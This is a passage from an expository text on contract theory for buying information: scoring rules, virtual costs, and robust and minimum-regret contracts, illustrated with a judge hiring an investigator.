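The judge's contract shows how the fixed prices disappear. Suppose she wants the investigator to learn nothing half the time and to reach a posterior of 0.1 or 0.9 the other half. His average learning cost halves from 0.15 to 0.075. If her cost were posterior-separable too, it would also halve, from 0.90 to 0.45. But the contract now needs a third report, "I don't know", for the posterior of 0.3. To keep the investigator willing to send it, she has to pay him 0.40 for it if the defendant is guilty and 0.90 if he is innocent. The investigator could then earn 0.75 on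 average by sending this report every time without investigating, so his rent stays at 0.75 and the judge pays 0.825.

With two states and the quadratic cost, more information always costs the judge more. A case with three suspects shows how it can cost less. Suppose one of A, B and C is guilty, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Write a, b and c for the investigator's posterior probabilities, and let the price of a posterior be

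4(c − 0.5)² + (0.25 + c)(a − b)²

The first term is the price of finding out about C. The second is the price of telling A from B, which is lower when C is probably innocent. This price function is convex, so a more informative investigation never costs the investigator less.

The judge first asks only about C. Half the time the investigator concludes that C is 90 percent likely to be guilty, and half the time that C is 10 percent likely to be guilty, with A and B still equally likely. The investigation costs him 0.64. The cheapest contract without fines pays 3.20 for a correct report about C and nothing for a wrong one. He is right 90 percent of the time, so the judge pays 2.88 on average.

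Next, she asks him to also compare A with B whenever he thinks C is probably innocent, until one is 80 percent likely to be guilty and the other 10 percent. His learning cost rises to 0.73, but her average payment falls to 2.83.

| Report | A guilty | B guilty | C guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 3.47 | 2.49 | 0 |
| "B" | 2.49 | 3.47 | 0 |
| "C" | 0 | 0 | 2.93 |

The payment for correctly naming C has fallen from 3.20 to 2.93. The investigator now has another reason to find out about C, because comparing A with B costs less once he is fairly sure that C is innocent. The judge can therefore pay less for correctly naming C, and she saves more in rent than the added cost of learning. Naming B when A is guilty still earns 2.49, because it correctly clears C.

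A judge who only had to decide whether to convict C would therefore save money by also asking about A and B, even though she has no use for the answer. This can't happen in the basic persuasion model, where the sender loses nothing by merging two results that lead to the same action. Here, merging the reports that name A and B would make the judge pay more.

The persuasion model's other limit still applies, since Sharma and colleagues show that the principal never needs more posteriors than there are states. In persuasion, this bound holds because the sender's payoff is an average of points on his graph. The principal's payoff isn't such an average when the indirect cost isn't posterior-separable, so the bound has to be proved another way.

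Whitmeyer and Zhang have the principal randomise between contracts. The judge who wanted an investigation half the time could toss a coin before hiring anyone, then offer the contract that pays 1 for a correct report on heads and nothing on tails. This gives her the same information as the contract with three reports, but it costs 0.45 on average instead of 0.825. Her payoff from the coin toss is the average of her payoffs from heads and tails, so she can do at least as well by skipping the toss and choosing the better of the two. By the same reasoning, she can split any experiment with more posteriors than states into simpler ones, each with no more posteriors than states, and choose the best of them.

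With simpler experiments, the judge also doesn't have to rely on the agent's goodwill. Under the contract with three reports, the investigator earns 0.75 whether he looks every time, half the time or never, so the judge can only hope that he chooses half. Sharma and colleagues prove that at least one optimal experiment can always be paired with a contract that makes the agent strictly prefer it to every alternative. With two reports and posteriors of 0 and 0.816, the investigator earns less if he chooses any other investigation.

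## What if the agent only chooses whether, or how carefully, to look?

Many investigators can't choose among all Bayes-plausible sets of posteriors, as the prosecutor can. A laboratory technician has one forensic test, which he can run or skip. A weather forecaster can take more readings or fewer, but each provides much the same kind of information. The judge still has to make these agents do the work and report the results honestly, but she doesn't have to worry that they will design a different investigation from the one she wants.

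### One test, run or skipped

Suppose the technician can run the forensic test from the first section. The test moves the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.75 with probability 0.28, and to 0.125 otherwise. If he skips it, he can invent a result, and the judge can't fine him.

Let G be the convex function that defines the scoring rule. The agent's expected score is G(0.3) if he skips the test, and the average of G(0.125) and G(0.75), weighted by the probability of each result, if he runs it. He runs the test if the gain in expected score covers his cost.

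*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the rule that maximizes this gain when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Without a cap, the judge could increase the gain indefinitely by scaling up all the payments. The best rule is V-shaped, with its point at the prior. For a prior D below one half, *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) describes it as a choice between a bet that pays 1 in the less likely state and one that pays D/(1 − D) in the more likely state. In our example, the technician receives 1 for correctly reporting guilt, 0.43 for correctly reporting innocence and nothing for a mistake.

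| Payments | He expects, if he skips the test | He expects, if he runs it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule: 1 minus the squared error | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 1 for any correct report | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 1 for a correct report of guilt, 0.43 for one of innocence | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Under the V-shaped rule, the technician will run the test if it costs up to 0.18, more than twice the limit under the quadratic rule.

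The point belongs at the prior. For any convex G, the straight lines from its value at 0.3 to its values at 0 and 1 never fall below the curve. If the judge replaces the curve with these lines, she pays a technician who skipped the test the same as before, and one who ran it at least as much. The lines also never require a payment outside the limits. The contract that pays 1 for any correct report has its point at 0.5, which makes innocence the better guess without the test. The better rule cuts the reward for that guess until both guesses are worth 0.30.

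The judge needs to know only the prior to write this rule. The quadratic rule can be written without knowing the prior, but it can do much worse. Li and colleagues show that if the best rule gives a gain of c, the quadratic rule can give as little as c², so it is weakest relative to the best rule when the test is only slightly informative. They also show that no single rule written without knowledge of the prior can guarantee more than 32c², so the quadratic rule is a reasonable choice for a judge who doesn't know the prior.

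A rule with its point at the prior suits an agent who looks only once. But suppose an early clue moves the technician's belief to 0.5, and a second test would move it to 0.35 or 0.65. Both are above the prior of 0.3, so he would report guilt either way and has no reason to run the second test. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* describes this as an obstacle to paying for research that takes time, because the rule that gives the strongest incentive at one moment isn't the strongest at another.

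### The cheapest payment for one test

The judge may care more about what she pays than about the highest cost she can cover. Papireddygari and Waggoner find the cheapest contract that makes the agent run a given test when payments can't be negative but have no upper limit. They offer one bet for each state, which pays only if that state occurs. The bet on state ω pays α/p₀(ω), where p₀(ω) is its prior probability and

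α = (cost of the test) / (E[max over ω of p(ω)/p₀(ω)] − 1)

The ratio p(ω)/p₀(ω) is the factor by which the evidence has raised or lowered the probability of ω, and the agent bets on the state with the highest ratio. For the forensic test, the highest ratio is 0.75/0.3 = 2.5 after a positive result and 0.875/0.7 = 1.25 after a negative one. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 1.6. If the test costs 0.098, as it does under the quadratic cost with κ = 1.25, then α is 0.098/(1.6 − 1) = 0.164. A correct report of guilt pays 0.55 and a correct report of innocence pays 0.23.

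These bets are in the same 7-to-3 proportion as those of Li and colleagues. The technician can expect 0.164 from either bet without looking, which is also his rent. The judge pays 0.26 on average.

In the previous section's model, an investigator who could choose any experiment would need to be paid 0.88 and 0.68 for correct reports, an expected payment of 0.62, to produce the same posteriors at the same cost. If the judge offered him the technician's contract, he would stop at posteriors of about 0.14 and 0.46, and she would acquit at both. She would pay the extra 0.35 to make him choose the forensic test over every other experiment.

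The judge may therefore prefer an agent with fewer options. If a correct verdict is worth 4 to her, the technician raises her payoff by 0.30, while the flexible investigator could raise it by at most 0.04. But if she could fine either agent, she would pay only the cost of learning. She would then prefer the investigator, because buying the whole truth from the investigator would net her 3.74, while buying the test from the technician would net her 3.26.

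Papireddygari and Waggoner's formula works for any number of states. With three suspects whose prior probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, correctly accusing either of the first two pays twice as much as correctly accusing the third. An upper limit on payments complicates this. In Li and colleagues' version with several states, the agent may choose any payments between 0 and 1 whose expected value at the prior stays within a fixed budget. He assigns a payment of 1 to the state the evidence has favoured most, then to the next, until the budget runs out.

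Li and colleagues came to the subject through peer grading, in which students mark each other's work and the teacher gives them marks for accuracy. The usual method scores each item of the rubric separately and averages the scores. Suppose there are ten items, each equally likely to be right or wrong, and a careful reading has a one in ten chance of settling each one. Under averaging, the student gains 0.05 from reading carefully. If he can instead choose, after reading, to be scored on just one item, he has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one he is sure of, and his gain is about 0.33. Li and colleagues prove that letting the agent choose what to be scored on is optimal when the possible posteriors are symmetric about the prior, and otherwise achieves at least one eighth of the optimum.

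### Choosing how carefully to look

A forecaster predicting tomorrow's temperature decides how much care to take. Wu (2026), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, models his reading as

s = θ + ε/λ

where θ is the true temperature, ε is random noise and λ is the precision he chooses at a cost. The noise is symmetric and most likely to be near zero. The principal sees neither the reading nor the precision. She has a fixed budget, cannot fine him, and has no other use for money she doesn't spend, so she wants the highest precision the budget can get her.

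Under a mild condition, she should pay the whole budget if the forecast falls within some distance d of the truth, and nothing otherwise. This contract gives the forecaster no reason to lie, because he is most likely to be paid if he reports his best estimate.

The condition concerns how the probability density of the noise, φ, falls as errors get larger. Wu defines its elasticity as

η(x) = −xφ′(x)/φ(x)

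which is the percentage fall in the density when the error grows by 1 percent. The condition is that once η has reached 1, it never decreases, except that any movement below 1 is harmless. In symbols, max{η(x), 1} never falls as x increases. The normal distribution, for which η(x) = x², satisfies it, and so do the Laplace, logistic and uniform distributions.

The number 1 matters because, when the forecaster takes more care and raises his precision by 1 percent, the density of an error of size x changes by 1 − η(λx) percent. With normal noise, errors within one standard deviation become more likely and larger errors less likely, so paying for small errors encourages care and paying for large ones discourages it. The principal may still have to pay for some errors beyond one standard deviation to get him to accept the job. When elasticity is rising, paying for the smallest of these does the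 least harm, so she should widen the window outward from the centre without gaps.

Wu gives an example in which this fails. Over most of its range, the density is proportional to exp(1/|x|), which falls steeply near the centre and more gently further out, so its elasticity decreases. The principal can then get higher precision by refusing to pay for some moderately small errors and paying for some larger ones instead. Wu also proves that whenever the condition fails, no single cutoff is optimal for some increasing, convex and smooth cost function.

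The principal still has to choose the cutoff. If the window is too narrow, the forecaster will probably miss it even when he is careful, and if it is too wide, he will probably hit it even when he is careless. Suppose the noise is normal, the prize is 1, and a standard error of σ degrees costs him 1/σ², as it would if he paid a fixed amount for each independent reading and averaged them.

| Cutoff (degrees) | Standard error he chooses | Chance of winning | Cost of his effort | He keeps |
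|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.69 | 29% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2.03 | 2.03 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 90% | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 3.02 | 95% | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The best cutoff equals one standard error at the precision the agent chooses in response to it. Raising the cutoff makes extra care more valuable to him until it reaches that point, and less valuable after that. The rule fails if he would turn down the job at that cutoff. For example, if he also had to spend 0.5 on equipment before starting, he would refuse a cutoff of 2.03, because it leaves him only 0.44. The principal should then use the smallest cutoff he will accept, about 2.30 degrees, which raises his standard error slightly to 2.05.

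A principal who values unspent money has another reason to avoid wide windows. In the table, a cutoff of 4 degrees gives a standard error of 2.43, and she pays 0.90 on average. A cutoff of about 1.16 degrees gives the same standard error, but the forecaster wins only 37 percent of the time, so she pays 0.37 on average. Wu shows that a cutoff is still the cheapest contract for this principal if the agent is risk neutral and the cost of precision is convex and zero at zero precision. The condition on the noise changes, however, to require that η not decrease while it is below 1 and not drop below 1 once it has reached 1. Normal noise meets this condition too.

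The result assumes a prior in which every temperature is equally likely, so the chance of an error of a given size doesn't depend on the reading. Wu extends it to a normal prior with normal noise. With other priors, the best window would generally vary with the forecast. In Osband's model, the forecaster also chooses his precision, but the principal wants to minimise the sum of the squared error and the payment, and the best contract is based on the squared error.

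### A technician who dislikes risk

Wu's forecaster receives either the whole prize or nothing, so his attitude to risk doesn't affect what he reports. A scoring rule with more than two payments is harder to design correctly. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, return to the single test with payments between 0 and 1, but give the agent the utility function −e^(−θm) for money m. The principal knows θ, which measures the agent's dislike of risk. At θ = 2, for example, the agent values an even chance of winning 1 the same as a certain payment of 0.28.

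To find the rules under which this agent is honest, Liu and Saona replace each payment s with e^(−θs). The agent wants to minimize the average of these numbers. A rule is proper if and only if the transformed payments are the heights of lines that touch a positive concave function from above. This is Savage's theorem with a concave function in place of a convex one, and the earlier argument with two straight lines still works. The best rule's function again comes to a point at the prior, and its payments depend only on the prior and θ.

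The judge can derive it from a rule for a risk-neutral agent, but she has to choose the right one. Start with the technician's two bets and add 0.57 to both payments in the innocent state. A report of guilt now pays 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.57 if he is innocent, and a report of innocence pays 0 or 1. This leaves a risk-neutral technician's incentives unchanged. Then replace each payment s₀ with

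s = −(1/θ) ln[1 − s₀(1 − e^(−θ))]

This is the certain sum that the agent values as much as a lottery paying 1 with probability s₀. Payments of 0 and 1 stay the same, and at θ = 2 the payment of 0.57 becomes 0.34. The table shows the highest cost at which the technician would run the forensic test.

| Report guilt pays (guilty / innocent) | Report innocence pays (guilty / innocent) | Highest cost, risk neutral | Highest cost, θ = 2 |
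|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 / 0.43 | 0.180 | 0.135 |
| 1 / 0.57 | 0 / 1 | 0.180 | 0.077 |
| 1 / 0.34 | 0 / 1 | 0.164 | 0.251 |

With the right contract, the risk-averse technician will bear a higher cost than a risk-neutral one would under any contract, because the test also works as insurance. If he reports innocence without looking, he gets nothing 30 percent of the time. If he runs the test, he gets nothing 9 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time he gets the full payment of 1. But the judge's average payment is 0.86, compared with 0.48 under the first contract. Liu and Saona's principal doesn't try to save money, so their result doesn't conflict with Whitmeyer and Zhang's finding that risk aversion makes information more expensive.

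The insurance effect grows with risk aversion only up to a point. In Liu and Saona's example, a test moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, and a correct report pays 1. The highest cost he will bear for the test is 0.25 if he is risk neutral and about 0.263 at θ = 0.69, but it falls towards zero as θ becomes large. This is because an extremely risk-averse agent cares almost entirely about the worst case, and a test that can be wrong still leaves him with a chance of getting nothing.

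If the principal doesn't know θ and wants a rule that is proper for every risk-averse agent, she must either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount when the state the agent called more likely occurs and a lower fixed amount when it doesn't. The only exception is that she has some freedom in what she pays for reports of complete certainty. Paying the two fixed amounts puts the point at 0.5 whatever the prior is. For our technician, paying 1 or 0 in this way covers a cost of up to 0.14 if he is risk neutral and up to 0.18 at θ = 2.

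### When the report changes the outcome

The judge's verdict has no effect on whether the defendant is guilty, so she can act on a report and still check it against the truth. An investor's decision often affects the evidence she has for checking the report. *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) studies a principal who hires an agent to research a project and then decides how much to invest. She never learns whether the project was good, only whether it succeeded, which also depends on how much she invested.

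In their working paper, *Contracting for Research* (2018), the principal advances the cost of the research, and the agent can secretly keep some or all of the money instead. If he does the research, he learns whether the evidence is positive or negative and how strong it is. To get him to do it, she promises a reward if he reports a positive finding and the project succeeds, or if he reports a negative finding and it fails. Like the recruiter on commission, he cares about her decision only because of his contract, but the contract gives him a reason to exaggerate. She invests more when he overstates a positive finding, which makes success more likely, and less when he overstates a negative one, which makes failure more likely, so either exaggeration raises his chance of a reward.

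She can restore honesty by adding a fixed payment that is largest for weak findings and falls to zero for the strongest finding he may report. This is expensive because he is most tempted to claim the strongest finding, and she has to pay him enough for every weaker report to offset that temptation. So she commits to treating all findings above a certain strength alike. Her investment after very strong evidence is then slightly wrong, but she can reduce the fixed payment for every weaker finding. If she groups only a narrow range of the strongest findings, the saving always exceeds the loss. She shouldn't ask only for a thumbs up or down, because a contract that also uses moderate differences in strength does better for the same rent.

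After these adjustments, the agent's expected payment is again V-shaped in his posterior, with its lowest point at the prior. He earns more rent when the prior is close to 0 or 1, because he can then guess the answer without doing the research.

Häfner and Taylor add in their 2022 article that the agent wants to understate his findings when investment is cheap. This fits the working paper's description of how projects succeed. If investment is cheap enough, a good project will probably succeed anyway, and extra money improves a bad project's chances more. Strong good news would then lead the principal to invest less and make success less likely, so the agent understates it. In this case, they find that the principal should ignore mild recommendations instead of extreme ones.

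## What if the principal does not know the agent's costs or methods?

So far the judge has known the investigator's exact cost of learning and used it to set his payments. In practice, laboratories and detectives know their own costs much better than their clients do. An investigator with low costs would like the judge to think they are high, so that she pays him more.

Yoder studies this problem for a principal who can verify the result of the experiment. The principal knows the shape of the researcher's cost function but not κ, the number that multiplies it. She has a list of possible values of κ, called *types*, and a probability for each.

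Suppose the investigator's cost is κ(x − 0.3)², where κ is equally likely to be 1.25 or 1.625. If the judge knew κ, she would ask a low-cost investigator for posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 and pay him 0.150. She would ask a high-cost investigator for posteriors of about 0.19 and 0.81 and pay him 0.089. But if she offers both deals without knowing κ, the low-cost investigator takes the high-cost investigator's deal. He is paid 0.089 for work that costs him 0.068, so he makes a profit of 0.021.

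### A persuasion problem for each type

To get the low-cost investigator to do the more thorough job, the judge has to leave him at least the profit he could make by posing as a high-cost one. This profit is the difference between the two values of κ, 0.375, times the variance of the posterior in the high-cost investigator's experiment. When she asks a high-cost investigator to learn more, she therefore pays twice, first for his extra work and then in extra rent to any low-cost investigator she hires. Yoder combines the two in a *virtual* cost:

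virtual κ = κ + (probability of a cheaper type / probability of this type) × (gap to the next cheaper κ)

The high-cost investigator's virtual cost is 1.625 + (0.5 / 0.5) × 0.375 = 2. The low-cost investigator's virtual cost is his actual cost, 1.25, because no investigator has a lower cost.

The judge can now deal with each type separately. She chooses the experiment that maximises

E[max(x, 1 − x)] − (virtual κ) × E[(x − 0.3)²]

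which is a persuasion problem with costly information. The judge is in the sender's position, and she concavifies her own value function minus the virtual cost. With a virtual κ of 2, the best posteriors are 0.25 and 0.75.

| | Low-cost investigator | High-cost investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Posteriors if the judge knows κ | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.19 and 0.81 |
| Posteriors if she doesn't | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
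| Average payment if she knows κ | 0.150 | 0.089 |
| Average payment if she doesn't | 0.158 | 0.037 |
| Rent if she doesn't | 0.008 | 0 |

Hiring an investigator this way raises her payoff by 0.0275 on average, compared with 0.034 if she knew κ and 0.025 if she made an offer that only low-cost investigators would accept. If low-cost investigators made up 70 percent or more of the pool, the high-cost investigator's virtual κ would be at least 2.5 and she would stop hiring him.

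Yoder proves that both patterns in the table hold whenever there are two states. Researchers with lower costs run more informative experiments, and every type except the one with the lowest cost runs a less informative experiment, in Blackwell's sense, than it would if the principal knew its cost. The high-cost investigator's posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75 both lie between the 0.19 and 0.81 it would produce with a known cost, so nobody who relies on its findings can gain from the change, whatever decision they face.

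It isn't obvious that lower costs have this effect, because a researcher who spends more might learn something different instead of learning more. To see why it holds, suppose the judge's best plan for the low-cost investigator sometimes left him at 0.5, between the high-cost investigator's posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75. Since her best plan for the high-cost investigator takes him to those posteriors, continuing to them from 0.5 must be worth at least its cost at his virtual κ of 2. At the low-cost investigator's virtual κ of 1.25, continuing is worth strictly more than its cost, so stopping at 0.5 can't be best.

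With three or more types, a type with a higher κ can have a lower virtual κ if it is much more common than its neighbours. The principal then asks some neighbouring types for the same experiment.

### Paying both types by results

If the judge can observe the whole investigation, she offers a choice of two jobs, one paying 0.158 and the other 0.037. If she sees only the result, an investigator could combine results from the two jobs, for example by aiming for 0.25 and 0.9. Yoder shows how to set payments that make such combinations unprofitable. He starts at the prior and works outward:

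- For posteriors from 0.25 to 0.75, the judge pays the high-cost investigator's cost, 1.625(x − 0.3)².
- For posteriors outside that range, she pays the low-cost investigator's cost plus a straight line, 1.25(x − 0.3)² + 0.15x − 0.0366.

The line makes the two formulas agree at 0.25 and 0.75.

| Posterior | Payment | Low-cost investigator's profit | High-cost investigator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
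| 0.1 | 0.028 | −0.022 | −0.037 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.329 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.548 | 0.098 | −0.037 |

The high-cost investigator breaks even at any posterior from 0.25 to 0.75 and loses money outside that range, so he has no reason to copy the low-cost one. The low-cost investigator's profits at the four posteriors lie on a straight line, and his profit anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 is below that line. By the secant-line condition, no experiment earns him more than the one the judge wants. Each investigator is indifferent between the job meant for him and some others, so the judge still relies on him to choose the right one.

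The average payments are 0.158 and 0.037, the same as when the principal could observe the investigation. Yoder proves that this holds for any plan she would want to carry out, so she loses nothing by paying for results instead of methods. But if she wanted a lower-cost researcher to run a less informative experiment than a higher-cost one, she could not arrange that by paying for results alone.

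Yoder applies the model to the US government's contracts with Moderna and Novavax for Covid-19 vaccine trials. The government reimbursed the costs it could observe, added a fixed fee and wrote the trial designs into the contracts. Moderna at first resisted parts of the design as too burdensome, which suggests that it had costs the government couldn't see. Neither contract offered a menu, so Yoder has to treat the negotiations as a way of finding out those costs. The model more closely fits lawyers who take a percentage of a settlement. If stronger evidence always brings a larger settlement, a schedule of percentages can reproduce any payment for results.

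With more than two states, researchers with lower costs do not necessarily run more informative experiments. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Researchers* (Wang 2023) gives an example with three equally likely states and an entropy cost. Each type's experiment has three possible posteriors, which form a triangle. The lower-cost researcher's triangle is larger, but two corners of the higher-cost researcher's triangle lie outside it, so some decision makers would prefer the higher-cost researcher's findings. Wang shows that lower-cost types still run experiments with a higher cost.

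Paying for results is more complicated when the principal does not know the researcher's costs or methods. If the researcher first declares his costs, as applicants for research grants do in a budget, the principal can base payment on both the declaration and the result, and do as well as if she had observed the method. Without a declaration, she can do as well only under a condition that depends on the cost function. The condition always holds if all the results of each experiment cost the same to produce.

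### Guarantees against unknown methods

Yoder's principal must know every possible type of researcher and how likely each one is. She must also know that the researcher has no methods outside her model, but a client who hires a specialist may know very little about which methods the specialist could use.

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies ordinary work and asks what a principal can guarantee herself when she knows only some of the actions available to the agent. *Robust Incentives for Effort* (Carroll 2013), a short account of this research, gives an example in which the agent has a known way to produce an expected output of 90 at a cost of 10, and the principal pays him a third of whatever he produces. The known method would leave him 90/3 − 10 = 20, so he will use another method only if it leaves him at least 20. His third of the expected output must then be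 worth at least 20, so the principal's two thirds must be worth at least 40.

Paying the agent a share α of output guarantees the principal (1 − α)(90 − 10/α), which is highest when α is one third. In general, the best share is the square root of cost divided by output, here √(10/90).

Other contracts lack this protection. Suppose the known method always produces 90, and the principal pays a flat 30 for any output of 45 or more. The agent again keeps 20 if he uses the known method. But if he has a free method that always produces 45, he will use it and keep 30, and the principal gets only 15. Under the one-third contract, the free method would have earned him only 15, so he would have turned it down. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states the general point that sharing output links the two payoffs in the ratio (1 − α)/α, so an unforeseen action that benefits the agent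 benefits the principal too.

Carroll proves that no contract gives the principal a better guarantee than the best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) summarises the proof strategy, which is to show that for any non-linear contract, there is a possible situation in which it earns the principal no more than some linear contract guarantees in every situation.

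Later papers derive linear contracts from other kinds of ignorance. In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026), the principal knows the average result of each level of effort but not how results vary around it. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) lets the principal choose her contract at random, and the best random choice is still among linear contracts. But in *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (2024), where the principal is unsure only about the agent's costs, linear contracts can't always achieve the smallest possible worst-case loss.

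### Sharing the value of a decision

An investigator produces information instead of output, so the judge would give him a share of the payoff from her decision. *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll 2019) derives the contract with the best guarantee for the principal when she knows only some of the expert's experiments, payments can't be negative, and the true state is revealed afterwards. That contract is linear with one change.

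The change helps the principal avoid sharing money she would have earned anyway. Suppose a company can make a basic, improved or luxury product, and an expert can research the market.

| Product | Payoff in a good market | Payoff in a bad market |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | 100 |
| Improved | 150 | 80 |
| Luxury | 200 | 0 |

The company could pay him a third of its payoff. Every product earns at least 100 in a good market, so the company can deduct 100 from its payoff in that state before calculating his share, without changing his incentives. It can't deduct anything in a bad market, because his payment would then be negative if he recommended the luxury product. He therefore gets 33 for recommending the basic product in a bad market.

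Carroll bases the expert's pay on a shorter list of decisions. The expert still tells the company which product is best, and the company still makes it. He also picks from a list with only the basic and improved products, and his pay depends on what that pick would have earned. The company can now deduct 80 in a bad market, so it pays him 7 instead of 33 for picking the basic product there. But his highest reward in a good market also falls, from 33 to 17, so he has less reason to look for evidence that the market is good. Carroll shows that under quite general conditions some contract of this form gives the best guarantee.

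The judge can't save money this way, because she has only two verdicts and each is worth nothing to her in one of the states. Suppose she knows that the investigator can run any experiment at a cost of 1.25(x − 0.3)² but suspects that he has other methods too. A share can guarantee her more than acquitting everyone only if a correct verdict is worth at least about 10 to her. When she was sure he had no other methods, she hired him once a correct verdict was worth about 3.8.

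### Why one half?

Carroll's principal needs at least one known experiment to calculate the share. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) assumes that the principal knows neither what the experts can find out nor what it costs them. She sees only their joint report and the outcome of the project she chooses.

When the principal does not know the agent's costs or methods, no contract can guarantee her a fixed fraction of the first-best payoff. If information worth 1 costs the agent 0.99 to produce, she must give the agent almost all of its value to get it. If it costs 0.01, the same contract leaves her with a tiny part of what she could have had. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore choose the contract that minimizes her worst-case *regret*, the first-best payoff minus the payoff she actually gets.

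With one expert, that contract gives him half of the principal's gain. Suppose information is worth v and costs c, and she offers the expert a share α. If αv is at least c, he acquires the information and her regret is αv − c, which is at most αv, when the information is free. If αv is less than c, he does nothing and her regret is v − c, which is almost (1 − α)v when αv is just below c. Raising α increases the first maximum and reduces the second. They are equal when α is one half, so her regret is never more than half the value of the first-best information.

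The same two cases rule out every other contract. When the information is free, the principal can't pay more than v/2 on average without her regret exceeding v/2. When it costs the agent just under v/2, she must pay at least that much to get him to acquire it. The agent must therefore receive exactly half the expected gain from every possible piece of information, and only a linear contract does this.

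The judge's payoff without evidence is 0.7. Relative to that, a correct verdict is a gain of 0.3 and a wrong one is a loss of 0.7. The investigator gets 0.15 if the verdict is correct and pays 0.35 if it is wrong. The table shows how this contract performs for different values of κ with the quadratic cost.

| κ | Judge's first-best gain | Gain with a half share | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
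| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 0.143 | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| 1.25 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

Halving the investigator's stake has the same effect as doubling his cost, as it did with the prosecutor. At κ = 1.25 he therefore does not investigate, although the first-best investigation would have been worthwhile.

The only conflict between them is that he values information at half its worth to her. The contract gives him a stake in her decision, but he never wants her to make a worse one. Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast this with paying him an exponential function of her profit, which would make him recommend risky projects even when a safer one had a higher expected profit. However, a linear contract gives him no reason to report accurate probabilities, because his pay depends only on her decision and its outcome.

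The contract also needs fines. If the investigator can't pay them, the judge has to give him half of her whole payoff instead of half of her gain, and he collects 0.35 on average for reporting innocence without investigating. If he can quit after seeing the evidence, he will do so whenever he is less than 70 percent sure of the right verdict. Neither problem arises if the principal can always reject a bad project at no loss.

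With n experts, each gets 1/(n + 1) of the gain, and the bound on the principal's regret rises to n/(n + 1) of the information's value. With two experts, each gets a third and the bound is two thirds. The bound applies to the equilibrium that is best for the principal, because the experts may all do nothing if each expects the others to.

The principal can do better if she knows more about the experts. Suppose two experts can get the same evidence at the same price, and every collection of evidence either contains something redundant or is useless if any part is missing. The best shares are then 40 and 20 percent, and the bound falls to 60 percent. Although the experts are identical, she gives one a larger share to cover cases where a single costly piece of evidence is enough.

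### Choosing between a prior and a worst case

If the judge offered a half share to the two investigators in Yoder's model, neither would investigate, and she would gain nothing. Yoder's contract raises her payoff by 0.0275 on average. If she has years of invoices from similar investigators and can verify their results, she has good reason to use it.

But suppose the low-cost investigator has a method she didn't foresee, such as a free database of alibis that leaves him at a posterior of either 0 or 0.45. She acquits in both cases, so the search is useless to her. Yoder's contract would still pay him 0.05 on average for it, so he would choose it over the investigation she wanted, which earns him a profit of only 0.008. With a half share, he would expect to earn nothing from the database. She could prevent this by paying only for the four posteriors in her plan. But a free search that left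 him at 0.1 or 0.45 would still earn him 0.012, even though she would acquit in both cases.

The worst-case approach suits a one-off job with unfamiliar methods, where the principal can measure how well her decision turned out. It works poorly when information is obviously cheap. A company shouldn't give a consultant half the gain from a $10 million decision for a report that costs $1,000 to write. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a result from Chassang (2013) to explain how even a rough upper limit on the cost lets the principal offer a much smaller share. If the best information costs at most 4 percent of its value, a 20 percent share lets her keep at least 64 percent of that value. Oesterheld and Conitzer leave open how much she generally loses by planning for the worst case instead of using a prior.

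### When the judge doesn't know what the agent already believes

The best rule for the technician with a single test has its kink at his prior, so the judge needs a different rule if the technician may have seen evidence before she hires him.

Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, look for the rule that maximizes the agent's gain from learning in the worst of several possible situations. They require the average payment to an honest agent to lie between 0 and 1, but allow individual payments to fall outside that range.

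Suppose the technician's starting belief is either 0.3 or 0.7. From 0.3, the test moves it to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, and from 0.7, to 0.5 or 0.9. A V-shaped rule with its point at 0.3 gives him a gain of 0.48 if he starts at 0.3, but no gain if he starts at 0.7, because all his possible beliefs are then on the same arm of the V.

The best rule here has a flat bottom from 0.3 to 0.7. It pays 1 for a correct report, fines him 2.33 for a wrong one and pays nothing if he says he is unsure. He now gains 0.33 from the test whichever belief he starts with. Chen and Yu show that when there are finitely many possible situations, some best rule always consists of straight pieces, as this one does, and they give an efficient way to compute it.

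Their results also support two familiar smooth rules. When an agent can keep learning in ever smaller steps, no single position for the point is right. Chen and Yu compare the incentives from each rule with the best available as the steps shrink. The quadratic rule is best when the agent's estimates barely vary any more, as with estimates from large samples. If he is learning the bias of a coin by tossing it repeatedly, the logarithmic rule is best. It pays according to the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened.

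### Learning the contract by hiring repeatedly

A court that uses the same technician for hundreds of cases can learn his costs from how he responds to different contracts. Suppose the judge pays him b for each correct report and slowly raises b until the technician starts running the forensic test. The test raises his share of correct reports from 70 to 84 percent, so if he switches at b = 0.70, the test must cost him 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.098.

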